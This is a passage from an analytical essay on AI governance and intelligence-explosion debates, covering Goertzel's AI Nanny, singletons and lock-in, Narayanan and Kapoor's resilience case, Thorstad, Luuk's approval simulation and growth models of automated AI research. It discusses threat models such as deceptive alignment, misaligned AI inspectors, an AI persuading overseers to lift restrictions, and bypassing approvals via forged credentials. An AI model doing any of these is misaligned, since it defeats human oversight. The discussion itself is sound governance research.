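The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it, and stopping technologies that threatened its work. It would not rewrite its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel admits he dislikes the idea, but compares the Nanny to government, which he also considers unpleasant but necessary.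 A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents the Nanny as one way that Chalmers's motivational defeaters could prevent an intelligence explosion.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Goertzel is right that a machine that never rewrites itself would be easier to build in one respect, because its goals wouldn't have to be kept intact through thousands of revisions. But somebody would still have to give it the right goals the first time. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligence that is friendly to people.

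Goertzel also assumed that designers would write the goals into the machine explicitly. He granted that this might be harder with a system whose workings its designers barely understood, such as a close copy of the brain. Today's models are much closer to that case, because they are produced by an automated training process. Although he calls the Nanny only mildly superhuman, he imagines it as far above people as people are above apes. He compares its supervision of human inventors to a person watching a room full of chimpanzees, who could not audit that person.

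Two of the Nanny's goals could also conflict. It has to stop technologies that threaten its control, yet people have to spend the 200 years developing the more intelligent machine that will replace it. As a safeguard, Goertzel would instruct it to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, though he concedes that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

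An AI Nanny would be one kind of "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligence would all qualify. People in a singleton could live under many different local arrangements.

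A singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. But when one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and warned that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

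In the 2018 paper on public policy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be worth favouring paths of development that give some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination were about to fail catastrophically. That actor would also be very well placed to carry out the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Stabilising the world and taking it over could require the same capabilities, and outsiders would have trouble telling which the actor was attempting.

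Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the problem of terrorism. New technologies give individuals and small groups more power to attack, so some scholars want states to watch their citizens much more closely. Torres objects that the same technologies are undermining states' ability to enforce the law at all, and argues that the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton", run by a friendly superintelligence under a "post-singularity social contract". For Torres, this makes it more urgent to solve the problem of controlling such a machine. The argument shows what people might gain from a trustworthy ruler but not how they could get one. Rost's objection that citizens could not follow the ruler's reasons would also apply to a friendly superintelligence.

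### Whether earlier promises would still bind

Agreements made before a take-off are useful only if people keep them afterwards. Finnveden lists several agreements that countries might adopt. One would bar any country from starting an intelligence explosion alone (a "first strike") unless another country had already started one or most other countries agreed. Another would convene about 1,000 people, drawn from countries in proportion to population, to spend a year deciding how to proceed. Countries could also promise not to use powerful AI to violate one another's sovereignty, including by superhuman persuasion.

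Finnveden calls this last group "dubiously enforceable promises", but thinks that even an act of the US Congress would have some value, because it would make the government more likely to keep them. That is plausible while officials still care about their reputations and voters can remove them, but much less plausible for a country so far superior that nobody can punish it.

Countries could therefore try to keep the power to punish one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across several democracies, and many parties to keep access to frontier models. A country that broke an agreement would then lose chips or computing power it needed. This protection would fade once the country could make everything for itself.

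AI could also make promises more credible. Two governments that had solved alignment could each entrust their agreement to an AI system that would carry it out even if their leaders later changed their minds. But a government could also use such a system to make a threat that nobody could call off. Finnveden knows of no good theory of how people should behave when such commitments are possible.

A promise that nobody can break also raises the problem of lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes very hard to change. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), argue that advanced AI would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds and reinterpret the founding documents. An institution made of AI systems could store an exact record of its original aims, restore damaged copies and compare every new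 member with that record. They think such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument doesn't show that anyone will build one, but it does mean that a mistake in the first agreement could last far longer than any constitution has.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date would help with an ordinary treaty, because the parties keep their own armies and courts and can stop obeying. It would help much less with an AI Nanny, which would still control the robots when its 200-year term ended.

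### Trusting the AI that decides what to trust

All these proposals face the difficulty that people must trust one AI before they can rely on it to judge whether another is trustworthy. A misaligned AI used as an inspector could approve a misaligned model, and the people relying on both would see only that the two systems agreed.

One reply is that trust can grow in steps. People might check a fairly weak system thoroughly, use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and so on. No step requires anyone to judge a system far beyond their own ability. But an error at one step can pass to the next, so the method needs evidence that each system can catch the faults of a stronger one, and that it tries to.

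Another reply is that people can often check an AI's work without trusting the AI, for example by running its mathematical proof through a simple checking program. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a good record on questions with checkable answers would justify some trust in an AI's answers to controversial ones. This hope is reasonable if the AI makes only honest mistakes, but weaker if it is deceptively aligned.

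Governments could also compare advice from several systems. If three companies trained their models separately, a secret loyalty in one of them would probably not appear in the others, and a disagreement would give officials something to investigate. Models trained on similar data with similar methods may still share the same faults.

Defenders can add that refusing AI help has dangers too. Without it, officials would have to judge unfamiliar weapons and treaties in very little time, and might rely on the companies they were supposed to regulate. Goertzel likewise says the Nanny should be judged by whether it is better than the alternatives, not by whether it is absolutely safe.

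The comparison works better for advisers and inspectors than for rulers. A ministry can stop using a forecaster whose predictions fail, provided it has kept enough human staff to manage without one. Competition may gradually erode that option, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn, and putting a Nanny in charge would remove it at once. Goertzel wanted people to gain experience with such a machine before giving it too much power, but the handover would still be a first critical try in Yudkowsky's sense.

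## The case that ordinary governance will still work

Bans, pacing and AI inspectors are all responses to a take-off, but some researchers doubt that a sudden one is coming. They expect regulators, courts and security engineers to cope with advanced AI roughly as they coped with electricity and the internet, clumsily at first and then better. They think people will have time to react, and that a very capable system will not necessarily gain much power.

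The best-known version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool, that it will spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too.

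### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence should measure power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguished intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of technology. They argued that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake people gradually, and human organisations could stay in control.

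Narayanan and Kapoor split the route to losing control into two steps: AI systems become more capable, and then they gain power. They accept that capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power somehow, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting power. They borrow most of their methods from existing engineering: giving each system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve decisions without checking them.

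Their confidence depends on a claim about the capability gap. They see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people working with AI. They offer two falsifiable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more here. If it fails, a system could persuade the people restricting it to lift the restrictions, and Bostrom's super-persuader would be a practical problem.

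The comparison with AI-assisted people also assumes that the assistant is honest. A team that cannot tell whether its AI is misleading it does not really have that AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive alignment as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a system's internals and using other AI to detect deception. The AI Futures Project disagrees with them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denying both that control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

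### Why adoption might take decades

A new AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product and organisations learn to use it. Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from switching power sources, and saw large gains only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

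Learning can also be slow when mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to be similarly slow wherever an AI can learn only by experimenting on people or organisations, as in medicine or economic policy.

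They say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because benefits and harms come mostly from using AI, not from developing it. That is the boldest part of their case, and it has two gaps. The first, which they concede in a later essay, is that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The second is that AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have trained it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, before any customer was involved.

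### Resilience instead of restriction

In that later essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They object that such a policy restricts people who have done no harm because of harms that have not happened yet, and that it often uses emergency powers that bypass normal lawmaking.

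Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI abilities scarce. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A determined government would have to license releases, then restrict downloadable models, then perhaps control what researchers publish. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

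This is a good argument against relying on secrecy for abilities that already exist. It is weaker against the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, because if nobody builds a stronger model, there will be no downloadable copy of it a few months later. It is harder to say whether governments could stop everyone from building one.

Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example comes from computer security, where free programs called fuzzers have for years found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers can use fuzzers too, but defenders have better access to their own systems, and fuzzing became one of their standard tools. The same approach to biological weapons would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

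Those who make this case accept that such transitions can be painful. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and today many hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. Fuzzers are also a limited precedent, because they do not choose their own targets.

Governments have done little to build resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the US federal government bad at all three. Restricting a few companies is tempting partly because a president can do it alone. Ordinary governance would not require emergency powers, but it would need a more competent government than the one they describe.

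They also worry more about people using AI to concentrate power or undermine democracy than about catastrophic misalignment, and their priorities reflect this. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is likewise more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others than of AI itself.

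### What changed by November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani when the three announced a new research organisation, STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether someone takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capability and its effects. All three take both seriously. They think many AI executives ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe. Other people treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and want technology to fit around them.

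In their new statement, Kapoor and colleagues concede a good deal about the speed of progress. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed reasons why research on AI methods might be stagnating, such as researchers crowding around a few popular ideas. They allowed that recursive self-improvement might be possible, but thought a gradual increase in automation more likely. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want regular measurements of how close it is, partly as an early warning. They also call for "dramatic institutional change", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people could keep control without drastic policies.

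Even if AI progresses fast, Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change in society. If AI designs drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials will become the bottleneck. Superintelligence enthusiasts tend to overlook this. Defenders of existing institutions tend to point it out and go no further, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask how trials could be made faster without making them less safe. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also object to the idea that AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

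Kapoor and colleagues also question how much we can infer about automated research from current progress. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence that agents could not yet replace a research team in 2026. But much of AI research has checkable results, such as whether a model trains faster or scores higher, so agents could speed up progress considerably without being able to write a good paper.

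### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Kapoor and colleagues leave it to future measurements to show how far self-improvement will go. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks there was never much reason to expect an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that general intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

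Much depends on growth being sustained. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 fitted the accelerating curve so well that it predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the total to level off at about 11 billion. Thorstad gives five reasons to expect something similar of AI:

1. **The claim is extraordinary.** Few things grow explosively for long, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence.
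2. **Good ideas become harder to find.** A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
3. **One bottleneck is enough.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole process runs only ten times faster.
4. **Physical limits intervene.** The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
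5. **Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it.** Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

The results of 2026 are most relevant to the demand for evidence. When Thorstad wrote, AI did little AI research. By September 2026, AI was the main cause of the acceleration that Amodei described. This could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a brief spurt, and Thorstad's argument allows for brief spurts.

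The fifth premise looks weaker than it did. Thorstad challenged believers to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The evaluation group METR now publishes one, the length of task that a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Thorstad could answer that METR's tasks mostly involve software, where progress is fastest and success is easiest to check.

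The evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so writing code is becoming less of an obstacle there. The slow parts now may be choosing worthwhile experiments and finding the computing power to run them, and the rejected papers suggest that AI was still poor at choosing experiments. Physical limits matter least in the near term, because software can improve without smaller transistors. One good year is little evidence of how quickly ideas become harder to find over many rounds, which economists try to capture in their estimates of the returns to research effort (r).

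*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related objection by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who asked why human level should be a special threshold. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a document from MIRI, also see nothing special about human level, but they infer from this that AI will not stop there. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

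### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the two best-known defences of an intelligence explosion fail. Chalmers compares Turing with an average person, but the example comes from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

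Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power, the effort applied to improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. Suppose that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. Bostrom drew the second assumption partly from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which he supposed had held under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since each doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

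That figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. After some 21 doublings, each new doubling also added about two million times as many transistors as the first. The research needed per additional transistor therefore fell steeply, much as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's reply works only if the fifth premise also holds, that huge increases in hardware bring modest increases in intelligence. That premise is one of those now being challenged.

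Even if Thorstad is right that there will be no intelligence explosion, governments might not have much time. A thousandfold increase in intelligence takes about ten doublings. If intelligence doubled every two years, as in one of Thorstad's examples, that would take twenty years. If it doubled every four months, steady exponential growth would produce the same increase in three years and four months.

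Thorstad concludes that slower growth would give other projects time to compete with the leading one and give people time to learn and react. Thorstad also suggests that it might be better to leave some of the work to later generations, who will be richer and better informed. This suggestion assumes that human-level AI is far off, which the five premises do not establish. They concern what happens after AI approaches human level, and AI could reach that level soon and then improve slowly.

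### Knowledge and permissions

Thorstad doubts that intelligence will explode, while Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, asks how much would follow if it did. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk defines intelligence narrowly. Of two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one proposes more hypotheses that turn out to be right. He defines knowledge as what a system can look up without running experiments or gaining new access, and control as the set of actions it is able and permitted to take.

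Luuk then writes a system's competence, its ability to affect the world, as

competence = IKC + KC + C,

where I, K and C are scores from 0 to 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers power that needs no understanding, like that of a mediocre dictator who inherits an army. Take a system with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1. Its competence is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. Halving its intelligence reduces this only to 0.175, but halving its control reduces it to 0.1.

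Control always wins this comparison because Luuk put C in every term. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and does not claim that anyone has measured it. It also leaves out the possibility that worries Vinge and Yudkowsky most, that enough intelligence lets a system obtain more control. Luuk deals with that separately, by listing what must happen for a superintelligence to cause a rapid catastrophe:

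1. Somebody creates a superintelligent system.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or acquires it quickly.
3. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous.
4. The knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. It promptly uses them to do so.

Governance can intervene at the second and third steps. Luuk compares a superintelligence to Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and measurements. A superintelligence would also have to wait for the results of experiments to learn what nobody yet knows.

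### The simulation

To quantify this, Luuk simulated an agent that works through 100 hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. The list includes worthless hypotheses, which outnumber the real ones nine to one in the harder settings. At each step, the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. A regular agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9. Each test takes the same amount of time for both agents.

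If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are useful, an agent's chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r, where β is 0.9 for the superintelligent agent and 0.1 for the regular one. When half are useful, the superintelligent agent succeeds 95% of the time and the regular one 55%, an advantage of only 1.7 times. When one in a hundred is useful, the advantage is about 8.3 times. In this calculation, it can never exceed nine times, the ratio of the two β values.

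Luuk ran six settings, with 100 runs for each of five levels of intelligence. Tests took one unit of time in digital settings and 100 units in physical ones. In two settings, ten hypotheses that many others depended on also needed approval, so testing them took twenty times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time each agent took to make every improvement it could find.

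| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no padding | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, some padding | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, no approvals | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no approvals | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

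Required approvals cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. They made that agent nearly five times slower, because it wasted almost no time on bad hypotheses and so spent most of its schedule waiting for approval. The regular agent, which wasted most of its time anyway, took only 1.6 times as long. Approvals would give overseers more time, but the superintelligent agent with approvals still finished well before the regular agent without them.

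Slow experiments set a minimum for the total time. Even a perfect agent, with a β of 1, needed 902 units in the physical setting without approvals, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. If a unit were an hour, the physical setting would take more than five weeks and the digital one less than ten hours.

As Luuk acknowledges, this is a stylised model, not a study of deployed AI systems, and several results depend on its setup. The ceiling of nine comes from the values chosen for β, and against an almost random agent, approvals in the digital setting reduced the advantage from 77 times to 18. The model fixes how long a test takes, although a superintelligence might invent quicker experiments or run many at once. An agent's β also stays the same throughout a run, so the agent never becomes more intelligent. Luuk argues that confirming one hypothesis to unlock others works like small-scale self-improvement,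 but it does not make the agent any better at choosing.

Most importantly for governance, the simulated agent cannot forge an approval, steal a password or persuade anyone to let it proceed. The simulation therefore shows how much time approvals could gain if an AI could not bypass them, but it does not test whether an AI could.

### The digital exception

Luuk accepts that the slowness of experiments offers little protection where everything happens inside computers. A system can try millions of ways to break into a network without waiting for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. Approvals could still help, but not if the system could bypass them before anyone responded and act as soon as it gained control. Luuk's examples are financial transfers at machine speed and stolen credentials that let an intruder reconfigure cloud computers.

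Believers in a fast take-off can argue that much of their case falls within this exception. AI research is largely digital, apart from the chips and electricity it uses, so the loop that makes systems more intelligent could run without a laboratory. Bensinger and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of Go and mastered it after only days of practice. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would also need only flaws in existing software, not new physics. On this view, physical experiments would slow a superintelligence only after it existed and had access to much of the world's computing.

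Critics can also deny that a superintelligence would need many experiments. Bostrom thought it might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that theories still have to wait for confirmation, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The example is persuasive for discovering new physics, but less so for a system trying to cause harm with knowledge people already have. Luuk says that if existing knowledge is enough, controlling access becomes even more important.

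Another reply is that every complex system has some flaw that would give an attacker control, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk grants that, if so, restricting control would ultimately be futile and only alignment would remain. But the superintelligence would have to find the flaw, gain the access needed to exploit it and finish before anyone reacted. Whether it could do so depends on how engineers built the target, which might be anything from a hospital's billing software to a missile launcher that needs two people with physical keys.

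Luuk therefore wants to "put physics in the loop" by making the most dangerous digital actions depend on something software cannot do alone. Two people might have to turn keys, or an approval might have to come through a separate device. Compulsory delays would give staff time to notice an attack, and dividing authority would mean that persuading one employee was not enough. Governments could require audits of what each AI system connected to critical infrastructure can do. These measures need no new theory of political legitimacy, and banks and armies already use some of them. The main threat to them is commercial, because companies sell AI agents partly by promising that customers will not have to wait for approval.

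### Whether to limit intelligence as well

In Luuk's simulation, less intelligent agents took longer in every setting, so a government might prefer to limit intelligence directly. Luuk argues that such a limit would be either too late or unnecessary. If take-off is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence as quickly as the system increases it. If take-off is slow enough for people to intervene, restrictions on knowledge and control will have time to work too. Luuk adds that a weakened system would be less useful, that somebody else's system could set off the explosion instead, and that even an unintelligent system can do great damage if people give it enough access.

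The dilemma is a good reason not to rely on turning down a system that is already improving itself. It is a weaker argument against pacing or a ban, which would apply before the system existed. Luuk says that in a fast take-off people must set up containment in advance, and they could set up limits on training in advance too. The other half of the dilemma assumes that restrictions on knowledge and control would hold during a slow take-off. Extra time would let people install these restrictions, but a much more capable system could still find a way around them. That danger is greatest in purely digital settings, where Luuk's protections are weakest, so a limit on capability could be most useful there.

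## How fast progress could run once AI does AI research

Thorstad expects diminishing returns to prevent an intelligence explosion, while Luuk expects slow experiments to limit what a superintelligence could do in the physical world. Both obstacles also affect AI research. Economists have modelled how strong these obstacles would have to be to stop progress from accelerating. In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers measured how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

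### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. It has two main quantities. Software quality, A, measures how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Effective research labour, E, counts the people and AI systems doing the research. The speed at which software improves is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a workforce of constant size adds the same amount to A every month, so each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

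While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. Software that halves the cost of running a model lets a developer run twice as many automated researchers. Software that makes training more efficient produces better researchers instead of more of them, and Chan and colleagues assume, with some hesitation, that this adds to effective labour in the same proportion. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives

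dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. Each doubling of research effort eventually leads to r doublings of software quality, and under full automation, each doubling of software quality also doubles research effort. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 1.4, for example, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, and if r is 0.7, each takes more.

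For their main example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how often software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of training. Nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months.

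By then progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The ninth doubling takes about 16 days.

If the same pattern continued, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the following two months. That is impossible, so something outside the formula would have to stop the pattern. The limits of software may be too distant to stop it early on. Nine doublings raise efficiency by a factor of only 512, while Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI has automated AI research.

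The example also starts at today's pace of progress, so it leaves out any immediate speed-up from the extra researchers that automation would provide. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

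### How well anyone knows r

The values of λ and β are averages from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. The paper's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values of r at which progress would slow down.

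Within these intervals, progress could either slow down or speed up. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 0.73, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about eight years. If r is 3.21, progress becomes ten times as fast in less than six months.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would have to be about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. Researchers know even less about the difference between λ and β, which determines how quickly progress accelerates, than about their ratio, which determines whether it accelerates at all.

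The estimates of r may be too high, because they come from years in which developers also greatly increased their computing power, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that increase. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which could bias the result either way.

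Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. Nobody has checked that the equations still hold when a workforce grows from thousands to millions. Some problems have to be solved in order, no matter how many researchers are available.

### Whether research would run short of computing power

The growth model above leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, most of the automated researchers might spend their time waiting.

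*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and the condition for acceleration is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits total research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

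They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. In a model that counts raw computing power, this implies a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing power. But frontier models also grew, so the cost of one experiment at frontier scale rose faster than wages. A model that counts such experiments gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

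The evidence is too weak to choose between these results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong. The favourable result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

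Even a σ of exactly 1 could prevent acceleration. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input, the effective returns to labour alone fall to about a third of the original estimate, which puts them below 1.

AI research could speed up a lot before a shortage of computing power limited it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by the research group Epoch AI that a software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power ran short. Epoch AI noted that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity between labour and computing power, and the two initially mattered equally, unlimited labour would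 make research about 5.7 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.83 would raise the maximum to 32 times. Either speed-up could be too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

The speed of progress depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a key point of disagreement about a software-driven explosion. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, they can run a thousand times as many with the same chips. Researchers already predict some large-model results from small experiments, and AI might help them do it better. More efficient training methods would let a developer train a better model with the same chips, but a test at the new frontier would still use the same share of those chips, so the developer could not run more tests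 at that scale.

Some software improvements may be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If this gap is a basic feature of AI, software progress would run out when the supply of chips stopped growing. But the gap may exist because researchers were building large models and so found methods that suited them. The world's stock of AI chips has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in money to buy more.

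### Data, tasks that need people, and long training runs

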